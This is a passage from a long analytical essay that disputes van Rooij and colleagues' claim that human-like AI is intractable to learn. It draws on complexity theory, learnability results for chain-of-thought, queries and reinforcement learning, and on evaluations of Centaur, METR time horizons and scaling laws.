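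The travelling salesperson problem is one of Gwern's examples. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, although the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

These successes are consistent with Kwisthout and colleagues' warning about approximation, because the inputs have a structure that makes approximation easier. If the distances between cities are arbitrary, no efficient method can guarantee a route within any fixed multiple of the shortest one, unless P = NP. On a real map, a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route, and this restriction alone lets a simple method guarantee a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

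Protein folding may be similar. Naam cited it as a problem with exponentially hard cases, yet AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the structures of many natural proteins accurately. Evolution tends to keep proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins are not arbitrary cases of the problem.

Gwern adds that complexity classes don't reflect differences in speed and resources. A computer's running time may grow with problem size at the same rate as a person's, but the computer may perform each step far faster, and its owners can buy more machines. In the same time, a computer a million times faster can handle an input 1,000 times as large if the method takes n² steps, but can only add about 20 to n if it takes 2ⁿ steps. Engineers can also change the task, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision can find its way.

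Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP problems efficiently. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people got from evolution. If the tractable cognition thesis is right, people don't solve NP-hard problems in general either, so a machine can match them without doing so. The difficulty of tasks such as planning or proving theorems therefore gives people no advantage in principle. Finding a suitable program might still be too hard for engineers to build such a machine, and Gwern's examples do not rule that out.

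Complexity theory is still useful as a rough guide. In a forum discussion of Gwern's essay, one commenter wrote that a problem's complexity class is decent evidence of how hard it is in practice, especially if the result concerns approximate answers to average cases. The commenter added that complexity can't rule out general intelligence altogether, because people have it. *Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI*, another forum post, largely agrees with Gwern and describes complexity as a soft limit in some circumstances. *10 quick takes about AGI* predicts that even a superintelligence would be unable to break some ciphers, but says this probably wouldn't limit it much in practice, since it could often reach its goals in other ways.

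## How prior assumptions, worked steps and interaction make learning easier

Most hardness results for learning apply to a learner that sees only inputs and answers and must succeed on every data source in a large class. Engineers can relax these conditions by building assumptions about the data into the learner, training it on worked solutions, or letting it ask questions and try things out. Each of these makes some provably hard problems easy, but none makes every problem easy.

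### What the no-free-lunch theorems average over

Every learner has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that make it prefer some rules to others that fit the data equally well. Writers often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that no bias is better than another in general. David Wolpert's 1996 version shows that, for yes/no labels and any set of training inputs, every learner's accuracy on the remaining inputs is exactly 50% when averaged over all possible ways of labelling them.

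Suppose the bank records three yes-or-no facts about each borrower, so that there are eight possible records, and the learner has seen five of them. There are eight ways to label the other three. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets all three right in one case, two right in three cases, one right in three and none right in one, for a total of 12 correct predictions out of 24. A learner that always predicts the opposite does equally well.

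The average counts every labelling equally, and almost all labellings have no pattern. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are 1,048,576 possible records, and fewer than one in a thousand labellings has a description even 11 bits shorter than the full list of labels.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David proved a version without an average. For every learner, there is a task that it probably does badly and another learner does perfectly. As in the Ingenia theorem, this task can depend on the learner.

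The no-free-lunch theorems hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power, because the labels it has seen carry no information about the labels it hasn't seen. In the Ingenia theorem, a short program is guaranteed to predict the data, but finding that program is hard. An argument that real data have structure therefore answers the no-free-lunch theorems but not necessarily the Ingenia theorem.

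### Whether data and networks share a preference for simplicity

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real data are structured. It measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. A trained classifier gives an upper limit on this length, because anyone who has the classifier can store the labels compactly. A label to which the classifier assigns 90% probability takes up about 0.15 bits instead of 1. Even counting the compressed classifier, the labels of most of the paper's data tables and of two standard image collections took up far less space than a plain list, which would almost never happen with random labels.

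They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even in data unlike any they were designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, arranged the data as small images, and used these to train networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well, and a bound based only on how much the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

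Another experiment used number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions had a stronger preference for simple sequences. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights favoured repetitive sequences such as 0, 1, 0, 1.

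This is strong evidence that real data are not random labellings, but that is a weak claim. The evidence about networks is narrower than the term "Kolmogorov complexity" suggests. The formulas in the GPT-3 experiment used only addition, multiplication and integer division. A parity of 50 bits has a very short program, yet standard networks fail to learn it from random examples. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers do a limited amount of computation on each input, which rules out many short programs that would generalise well.

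Newer work is mixed on whether a preference for simple functions helps learning. Paren's networks found parities when they could have memorised their examples, but *Trapped by simplicity* argues that this preference can hurt learning when the data are noisy.

A preference for short programs reduces the data a learner needs, but it doesn't give the learner a way to find a short program that fits the data. If a program of 10,000 bits fits a million examples perfectly, then its error on new examples is at most about 6%, with 99% confidence, by the bound that Goldblum and colleagues use. A pseudorandom function also has a short program, but no efficient learner can find it.

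More specific assumptions can also save computation. A learner that assumes the label is a parity can use Gaussian elimination. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. Researchers believe this makes them particularly easy to train on natural images. He argues that some built-in assumption might likewise suit human behaviour, even if a search without it would be intractable.

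The Ingenia theorem covers every efficient method, so it covers every bias an engineer could build in. But the source in the theorem can vary with the method, whereas an engineer can choose a bias to suit one fixed source.

### Parity with a running total

Suppose the bank records five facts, and the label is the parity of facts 1, 3 and 4. A borrower with the record 10110 has three 1s among those facts, an odd number, so the label is 1. A learner that sees only the record and the label starts with 32 possible subsets of facts, and this example rules out half of them.

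Now suppose the data also include a running total, which is the parity of the relevant facts up to that point.

| Fact | Value | Running total | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | the total changed, so fact 1 is in the subset |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | nothing |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | the total changed, so fact 3 is in the subset |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | the total changed, so fact 4 is in the subset |
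| 5 | 0 | 1 | nothing |

If a second borrower has the record 01001, the total stays at 0, so facts 2 and 5 are not in the subset. The learner now knows the whole rule from two examples, but would have needed at least five with labels alone.

With the running total, the learner makes n separate choices between "in" and "out" instead of one choice among 2ⁿ subsets. The total also provides the signal that gradient descent otherwise lacks. Each new total depends on at most two numbers, the previous total and the next fact, no matter how many facts affect the final label.

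### Theorems about supplied steps

Researchers call a series of intermediate steps like these a chain of thought. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) contains the first proof that such steps can make an unlearnable problem learnable for a neural network. The training data includes the steps, and the network learns to predict each step from the correct earlier ones, which is called teacher forcing. After training, it relies on its own earlier steps, so errors can build up. But the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. If each of 100 steps has an error rate of 0.01%, the final answer is wrong at most 1% of the time.

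Their theorem covers every function that an efficient program can compute. One can convert the program into a circuit, in which each gate depends on only a few earlier results, and add the value of every gate to the training data. The network then learns the function in a polynomial number of updates. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any efficient learner to predict if the training data gives only the final answers.

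Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT, an early language model, to compute the parity of half of the input bits. The network learned the task easily with the worked steps, but without them it had still learned nothing on 32-bit inputs after more than two million updates.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that even linear predictors, which choose the next symbol using a weighted sum of the earlier ones, can learn any efficiently computable function when trained on examples that include the worked steps. In a single step, a linear predictor cannot compute the parity of two bits. Malach also trained a simple network to multiply four-digit numbers by writing out every step of the school method, and it got 96.9% of the answers exactly right.

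Here too, the training data include the steps. Malach notes that this moves the complexity of learning into the data rather than removing it, since the data must record the target's internal computation. He proposes measuring this complexity by the number of intermediate symbols the learner needs, which he calls length complexity. Shorter records can make each step harder to learn. If every step is a parity of up to k bits, a parity of n bits takes only about n/k steps, but the computation needed to learn each step by gradient methods grows exponentially with k.

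Malach concludes that if some program could achieve AGI, a simple next-token predictor could in theory learn to do the same from suitable data. His proof generates that data by running a model that already computes the target function, so for AGI, someone would need to have the program before the predictor could learn it. The theorem therefore shows that simple predictors can represent and learn such a program, but not how anyone could find one.

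In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn any parity of k bits in a single gradient update with teacher forcing. Without teacher forcing, the network builds each step on its own earlier outputs. It then needs about log₂ k updates, or five for a parity of 32 bits, and a filter that blocks later steps until the earlier ones are reliable. Both methods compare every step with the correct one during training, so the network never has to discover the steps.

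Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, compared learning with and without steps for the same class of functions. Each function repeatedly applies one rule, unknown to the learner, that adds a bit to the end of a string. The rule is a linear separator applied to the last d bits. When the data include all the added bits, linear programming finds a suitable rule in polynomial time. When the data include only the last bit, no efficient learner can guarantee even 51% accuracy, under an assumption that follows from standard cryptographic ones. A number of examples proportional to d² is enough in either case, so the steps mainly save computation.

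Joshi and colleagues also constructed a class of rules that can imitate every program up to a given length. When the learner is given the worked steps, the number of examples it needs depends mainly on the program's length, and the computing time is polynomial in the program's running time. The Ingenia theorem also concerns finding a program of limited length, but its learner gets only inputs and answers. In Joshi and colleagues' construction, the data include the program's internal state, what it writes and where it moves at each step, so the learner can almost read the program directly from the data.

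### Who supplies the steps

The theorems assume a complete record of every step. Human writing contains many worked steps, such as proofs, recipes and code comments, but people often leave out steps they find obvious, and they don't write down how they recognise a face or choose a word.

They also assume that all the records follow the same method. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) proves that learning can become cryptographically hard again when two sources always reach the same correct answers by different steps, even if the learner knows which source wrote each solution. The learner can train one predictor on each source's solutions, but each predictor is reliable only on the kinds of input that its source handled. If it is hard to tell from a new input which source would have handled it, the learner doesn't know which predictor to trust.

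The result applies when the learner must give a single answer and cannot choose its data. If it may give two answers, one from each predictor, one of them is very likely right. If it can choose which source to ask about which inputs, it can learn efficiently, and the number of solutions it needs from each source doesn't grow with the accuracy required. Joshi and colleagues see this as one reason engineers work so hard on selecting and rewriting training solutions. For example, the solutions in one large collection of worked mathematics problems were translated into a uniform format.

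*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable guarantee for learning the parity of all the input bits when the training data include the worked steps, and a much weaker one when they don't. This contrast is consistent with the older results, although a weak guarantee doesn't prove that learning is hard.

If nobody supplies the steps, the learner has to discover them, and learning is as hard as before. A learner that could efficiently work out the steps from inputs and answers could then train on them, so it could learn efficiently from answers alone. The cryptographic results rule this out for general sources.

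### Asking about chosen inputs

A learner that receives random examples may wait a very long time for an informative one. With membership queries, the learner can choose an input and ask for its label, which makes parity trivial to learn. It asks about a record with only fact 1 present, then one with only fact 2, and so on. Each label shows whether that fact is in the subset, so n queries are enough to identify it.

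Dana Angluin proved in 1987 that queries also make finite automata efficiently learnable. The learner cannot see the states an automaton moves through as it reads a string, but it can use queries to check whether adding the same ending to two strings gives different labels. If it does, the two strings lead to different states. Kearns and Valiant later proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, random examples alone are not enough for an efficient learner.

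Suppose the hidden automaton accepts a string if the number of 1s in it is a multiple of three. The learner queries each string below, first as it stands and then with a 1 added.

| String | Label | Label with a 1 added |
|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject |
| 11 | reject | accept |
| 111 | accept | reject |

The first three strings behave differently from one another, so the automaton has at least three states. The string 111 behaves like the empty string, so the learner guesses that 111 leads back to the starting state. The learner makes the same comparisons for 0, 10 and 110, and finds that reading a 0 never changes the state. After asking about 11 strings in all, it can draw the whole automaton.

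The learner then tests its guess on random examples. Any mistake reveals an ending that separates two states the learner had treated as one, so it adds a state and continues. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the strings. Random examples rarely let the learner compare different beginnings followed by the same ending, because two long random strings almost never differ only at the beginning.

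An engineer can also make queries about people by putting volunteers in chosen situations and recording what they do. This is slower than collecting existing text, and some situations are impossible to stage.

### Rewards, search and tools

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out responses, is rewarded for good ones, and becomes more likely to produce them. Because it doesn't have to copy anyone's solution, it might discover useful intermediate steps by itself if it can write them before its answer.

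*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simple case, a transformer can learn to work step by step when the reward depends only on its final answer. The input describes two chains of points linked by arrows and names a starting point on one of them. The transformer has to name the last point of that chain. Under a standard complexity assumption, a transformer of fixed depth cannot reliably solve long chains in one step. But a simplified one-layer transformer learned to follow the arrows one by one, without seeing any worked solutions.

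The system succeeds only with enough easy examples, in which the starting point is close to the end. A correct step from there soon leads to a reward, whereas one correct step from a distant start hardly affects whether the final answer is right. When easy examples are common, the system learns in polynomial time and can also follow longer chains. If they are too rare, its behaviour barely changes even after an exponentially long time. Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained existing language models on mathematics problems. School mathematics has many easy cases, but a good cipher has none, because a key that is almost right is no more useful than a random one.

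Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied an intermediate case in which worked solutions exist but are rare. Some of their parity examples show the running total after each bit, but most show only the final answer. A transformer trained on this mixture learns to produce correct worked solutions about as often as they occur in the data. Otherwise it guesses the final answer without showing any steps. If worked solutions make up less than a third of the data, a model that always picks the most likely next symbol gives only final answers and does no better than chance.

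Reinforcement learning can fix this quickly. Long solutions are always right and short ones only half the time, so each round of training on the correct responses doubles the odds of a long solution. If 1% of responses are long at the start, the odds are 1 to 99. After six rounds they are 64 to 99, so about 39% of responses are long, which is above the threshold.

In one experiment, a transformer trained on 50-bit parities, with worked steps in a quarter of the examples, was still guessing after about ten million training sequences. A short period of reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100%. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a similar result for a simpler model with a reward that also checks the steps, as long as worked solutions are not exponentially rare. If only one response in 2⁵⁰ were a worked solution, the system would need about 10¹⁵ attempts to produce one. Reinforcement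 learning therefore makes much better use of rare worked steps, but someone still has to supply them in the training data.

When training problems come with known answers, a learner given those answers could calculate every reward for a right answer itself, so the rewards add no information. Proofs that no efficient learner can succeed from answers alone therefore also apply to this kind of reinforcement learning. Ran-Milo and colleagues' system could still succeed because its task and its easy examples were favourable.

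A checker is more useful when it can grade answers to problems that nobody has solved. Proof checkers and software tests can do this, and they will accept a correct solution that no person would have written. A learning system can make many attempts and learn from the successful ones. But solutions that are easy to check can still be hard to find, as with NP-complete problems.

Tools such as a calculator or a code interpreter let the system skip steps it would otherwise have to learn. They perform computation but supply no new information about the source. A tool that runs a laboratory experiment or asks a person a question does supply new information, so it works more like a query.

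### Whether "any method" includes interaction

Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia use any learning method, but in the formal problem the method's only inputs are a size limit and a way of drawing samples. The theorem therefore covers every efficient way of processing those samples, including reinforcement learning with rewards calculated from them, simulated evolution, and search inside the computer. It doesn't cover a method that also receives worked steps, asks people about situations it chooses, or learns from the physical world.

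In the proof, each recorded behaviour is a single bit, so the hard cases contain no worked steps to learn from. Samples could contain such steps if each behaviour were a whole written solution, but the theorem doesn't show that learning from sources with such detailed behaviours is hard.

Queries alone would not be enough to avoid the hardness shown by the theorem. Hirahara's solver has the whole circuit that generates the examples, so it can answer a learner's queries about the label of any example the source could produce. A fast learner that relied on these queries would still give a fast method for an NP-hard problem.

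The reduction no longer works if the learner must be shown worked steps. To show how the short program reaches its answers, the solver would already need to have found the small group of participants that can reconstruct the secret, which is the problem it is trying to solve.

### Which hardness results survive

A general preference for short programs does not remove any of the computational hardness below, because each hard function has a short program. The table shows what happens when the learner sees every step of a program that computes the function, or can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

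| Hard to learn from random examples | With every step shown | With queries |
|---|---|---|
| Parities of many bits, for standard gradient training | easy | easy for a learner that asks about one fact at a time |
| Finite automata | easy | easy, by Angluin's method |
| Hirahara's sources, with a tight size limit | easy if the steps come from the short program | still hard |
| Pseudorandom functions | easy | still hard |

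The entries marked "easy" for worked steps require a complete and consistent record of those steps. If the record has gaps or mixes methods, as in the 2026 theorem of Joshi and colleagues, the learning problem can become hard again.

Pseudorandom functions remain hard to learn even when the learner can choose its inputs, because their definition already gives the tester that choice. But the steps of the calculation can reveal the key, so designers of encryption chips try to keep intermediate values from leaking through the chip's timing or power use.

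## Whether the performance of trained systems fits the claim

Van Rooij and colleagues also draw conclusions about existing AI systems, and measurements can check these conclusions. They write that these systems "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem", a standard that requires only doing slightly better than chance. They expect rigorous tests to show quickly that the systems behave differently from people, and they say that performance "cannot scale up" to situations as complex as those people deal with.

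These claims are about "human(-like or -level)" AI, as if that were one goal, but being human-like and being human-level are different properties that need different tests. A system is human-like if it responds as people do, mistakes included, and human-level if it does a task as well as people do. A pocket calculator is far above human level at multiplication, but it isn't human-like, because it doesn't make the mistakes people make, such as forgetting to carry a digit.

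### Centaur's predictions of human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the largest early test of whether a trained system can match human behaviour. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, trained further on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. Psych-101 contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on topics such as memory, gambling and learning. The further training adjusted added parameters equal to 0.15% of the model's size and took about five days on one graphics processor.

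Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. For each choice, they recorded the probability Centaur had given to the option the person picked, then averaged the logarithms of these probabilities. The table converts the averages back into typical probabilities (geometric means).

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
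|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar two-option task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Gambling task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments in the first row. The second row comes from an experiment about magic carpets, whereas the training data used the same task with spaceships. Psych-101 contained no three-option gambling tasks, so the structure of the experiment in the third row was new to Centaur.

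The third row can be compared with van Rooij and colleagues' standard. A program that picked randomly among the three options, using Centaur's probabilities, would match the person's actual choice at least 66% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Its expected match rate is the ordinary average of the probabilities Centaur gave to the choices people made, which is never lower than the geometric mean. Matching the actual choice is a stricter test than the formal problem, which accepts any response that a person might give.

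The results are weaker on logic questions based on a law school admission test, a subject that Binz and colleagues kept out of the training data. Centaur's average loss was 1.65, compared with 1.92 for Llama (lower is better). Questions on the real admission test have five options, and guessing evenly among five gives a loss of 1.61. The extra training helped, but this result doesn't clearly show that Centaur beat chance.

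A newer model, Chiron, uses a person's other answers or writing to predict how that person will answer a question. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its accuracy averaged 50.4% across 29 areas of behaviour, while leading general-purpose models scored between 39.3% and 41.8%. Chiron also simulated groups of participants in experiments it had not been trained on. It got the direction of the effect right in 90.5% of 42 comparisons, where coin tosses would average 50%. Its estimates of effect size were off by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, about the size psychologists conventionally call a small effect. The general-purpose models were off by 1.25 to 3.9 standard deviations.

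### What Centaur's critics found

Several critics suspect that Centaur predicts choices without using information about the task. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model could predict them fairly well from the sequence of key presses alone. Xie and Zhu (2025) raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. They removed the instructions in one condition and replaced them with an order to always answer "J" in another. Centaur ignored the order and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Given only the list of earlier choices, it still beat those models on two. It did worse in every altered condition than with the original text, so it was using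 some of the removed information. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

A larger test suggests the opposite. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained their own models on Psych-101 and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. They scaled the results so that each model's advantage over chance with the full text equaled 1.

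| What the model sees | Advantage that remains |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague words in place of stimuli and results ("a shape", "some points") | −0.12 |
| Only the earlier choices | −0.26 |

The models therefore depended mostly on what participants had seen and been told about their results. Another possible reason Oh and Gobet's models did badly is that the masked text looked unlike their training data. A model trained on masked text from the start might make better use of the earlier choices.

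Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. In one gambling task, option 1 pays off 80% of the time for 50 rounds, and then option 2 becomes the better one. A model that always predicts "same as last time" will be right in most rounds, because people switch only occasionally, but it will never switch when it plays by itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play on its own and found that in some runs it stayed with option 1 to the end. Their comparison data for this task came from a simple learning model, not people, but they used human data for two other tasks. In one, people explore more when they have more rounds left, and Centaur didn't show this pattern. In the other, a card-sorting task that was not in its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people.

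Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur by itself on the first of those two tasks, and found that its average winnings (54.1 points, against 52.8 for people) and its tendency to try uncertain options were similar to people's. Both teams' findings can be correct, because Centaur can match some averages of human behaviour while missing the effect that the experiment was designed to detect.

Prediction is the relevant test for van Rooij and colleagues' standard, because the situations in the formal problem come from human data and not from the program's own earlier choices. A program may also use shortcuts to meet the standard. An AI that is human-like in the everyday sense would also have to pass Namazova and colleagues' test.

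Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that Centaur's results can't be interpreted without carefully examining its training data. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Centaur models behaviour without cognition, and the same method could fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them. This is a serious objection to Centaur as an explanation of the mind, but it doesn't support the claim that trained systems fail to capture human behaviour even approximately, because it rests on the premise that Centaur predicts behaviour well.

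### Why success at a fixed size cannot refute the theorem

The Ingenia theorem would still be true if Centaur predicted every choice in Psych-101 perfectly, because it rules out only an efficient method that works for every source and for situations of every length n. A method can succeed on human experiments and still fail on Hirahara's locked shares, or on situations above some length. Even a lookup table can give the right predictions for any finite list of situations.

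Centaur counts against how van Rooij and colleagues apply the theorem. They infer that existing systems must fall short of the theorem's low standard, but one trained system that meets the standard on human data is enough to show that this inference is invalid.

Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that laboratory tasks are among the "trivially simple situations" where they accept that learning may be feasible. But a typical Psych-101 session is fairly long. Oh and Gobet give a median of 4,183 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 130,000 bits of plain text. However, much of that text repeats a template, and van Rooij and colleagues define n by the information that matters, which could be far less. Their reply would be hard to assess because they don't state the length at which situations stop being trivial.

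A better test would measure how far a system's accuracy exceeds chance as the relevant history grows from ten facts to a hundred and then a thousand. If accuracy fell to chance unless training resources grew exponentially, that would support van Rooij and colleagues, although it could not prove anything about longer histories.

### Tests of human-likeness

Van Rooij and colleagues cite *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024) as an example of a rigorous test that exposes weaknesses in AI systems. The test has 40 yes/no questions about short, simple texts. In one text, John deceived Mary and "Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy.

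Dentella and colleagues asked seven language models each question six times, three times allowing an answer of any length and three times requesting one word, and collected 1,680 replies. They also tested 400 people, who each answered half of the questions three times. As a group, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 83% of the time, two others were right 66% of the time, and at least one scored below chance. The models also changed their answers between repetitions more often than people did.

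These results fit van Rooij and colleagues' expectation, but some of the systems did better than chance. Dentella and colleagues argue that even GPT-4 falls short because 51 people gave perfect answers and it did not, but the other 349 people would also fail by that standard.

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), a group that included two of the same researchers, repeated the test in 12 languages, with 40 native speakers and 40 runs of each model per language (*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*). The table gives the estimated accuracy for four of the languages.

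| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

The scores of GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian did not differ significantly from people's. In every other case people did significantly better, and in Japanese the models were close to guessing. The three models came out between May 2024 and February 2025, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

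Comparing accuracy with a human baseline measures whether a model performs at a human level, but researchers have to compare mistakes to measure whether it is human-like. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) does this with seven kinds of difficult sentence, including garden-path sentences such as "While Anna dressed the baby slept", which readers tend to misread at first. The models were more accurate than people overall. The average gap between models and people was 17 percentage points on garden-path sentences and 35 on the other kinds, because the models did worse on garden-path sentences. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) finds that people and models also make similar mistakes in everyday reasoning about causes when one word of a problem is changed so that the correct answer changes.

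The most extensive evidence comes from 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, collected in a successor to Psych-101. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses this dataset to compare base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that companies trained further to be helpful or to reason correctly. Within the Qwen family, each generation of base models predicted human responses better than the one before. Further training made the predictions worse, and the decline grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The decline was largest for language and reasoning tasks.

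So the AI assistants that most people use become less human-like in one respect as they improve, much as van Rooij and colleagues would expect. The researchers attribute the difference to the intractability of learning human behaviour, but these results suggest a simpler cause. Companies train assistants to give correct and useful answers, which people often don't give. Further training on human choices has the opposite effect. Centaur, a model trained this way, predicted people better than the base model by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments outside its training data.

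### Long tasks and open problems

AI systems' performance relative to skilled people has risen quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures it by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a system completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon on its largely software-based tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

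AI systems have also solved problems that no person had solved. The pseudonymous writer djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, December 2026). Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs of general statements, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

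These results count against the claim that performance cannot scale up, if scaling up means reaching human level. They provide little evidence about human-likeness. A system that proves a theorem people had failed to prove for decades might even score lower on a test of human-likeness for doing so. Van Rooij and colleagues could also object that software and mathematics are narrow fields with checkable answers, whereas general intelligence has to deal with any situation. That objection limits what follows from the results, but it also makes the prediction weaker than "cannot scale up".

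Longer horizons also provide a rough check on how fast the required computation grows with task length. If it had doubled with every extra hour, going from one hour to 27 would have multiplied it by 2²⁶, or about 67 million, far more than any company's computing power grew in those 20 months. Slower exponential growth remains possible, since doubling with every five extra hours would multiply the computation by only about 37. METR's two figures also come from different sets of tasks, so comparing them can't establish which kind of growth applies.

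### What further improvement costs

Engineers predict the benefit of extra computation with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs. A common form is

error = E + A/C^α,

where C is the amount of computation and A and α are constants. E is the part of the error that no amount of computation removes, for example because people sometimes choose at random. The rest is the reducible error. To halve it, an engineer has to multiply C by 2^(1/α).

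Oh and Gobet's measurements allow a rough estimate of α for human behaviour. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on a sixteenth of Psych-101, then doubled the data four times. The average loss fell by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 with successive doublings. Under a scaling law, each gain is a fixed fraction of the one before. Here the gain halved over three further doublings, so the reducible error also halves with every eightfold increase in data, and α is about 1/3. Halving the error again would therefore take about 85 million human choices. For a model of fixed size that goes through the data once, it would also take eight times the computation. Oh and Gobet's longest training run took 49 hours on one processor, so the new run would take about 16 days. The data would be harder to get than the computation. The loss would fall by only about 0.015, a rough estimate based on four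 rounded numbers.

Language models in general improve more slowly. Measurements by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022 imply that α is roughly 0.15. At that value, halving the reducible error takes about 100 times the computation, and halving it three times takes about a million times the original amount.

The resources needed grow exponentially with the number of times the error is halved. But learning theorists measure growth against 1/ε, where ε is the error allowed, and by that measure the resources grow as a fixed power, about (1/ε)^6.7. This is polynomial, so it counts as efficient under the definition of PAC learning, though the resources needed are still large. If they grew as 2^(1/ε), reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.05 would multiply them by about 1,000, and reducing it again to 0.025 would multiply them by about another million.

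Diminishing returns are therefore not a sign of the intractability that van Rooij and colleagues prove. Their theorem concerns how the required resources grow with the length of the situations, and these scaling laws do not vary that length. A scaling law does not guarantee success either. Engineers fit it to past runs, so it may fail beyond them, and E, the loss that scaling does not remove, may be large.

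Adding more data of the same kind is also different from covering a wider range of situations. Oh and Gobet found that on new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion. On 18 experiments outside the training data, larger models were clearly better, and the improvement with size showed no sign of levelling off. But only three of their 14 trained models beat the best untrained one on those experiments. This imperfect transfer from one set of experiments to others is the best support in these data for the view that matching people across all domains is much harder than matching them in a few.

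### What would count against the decoy reading

According to van Rooij and colleagues, anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Taken literally, this makes their claim impossible to test, because any system that fails is a decoy and any test that a system passes was too easy.

The more specific claim that trained systems miss the theorem's low standard can be tested once someone fixes the situations, the possible responses and the chance level in advance. Centaur meets that standard by a wide margin on the three-option gambling task, so the claim is false for experiments like this one.

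The claim about human behaviour as a whole needs a test that defenders and critics agree on beforehand. The test would have to sample situations from many domains, including some the system's developers could not have prepared for, and let the system act by itself, as Namazova and colleagues did. People should also be able to pass it. Researchers could divide the human participants into two groups and measure how closely one group's behaviour resembles the other's. If a system resembled the first group as closely as the second group did, across all the domains, calling it a decoy would no longer be a claim about its behaviour. It could still be a claim about its inner workings, which the Ingenia theorem does not cover.

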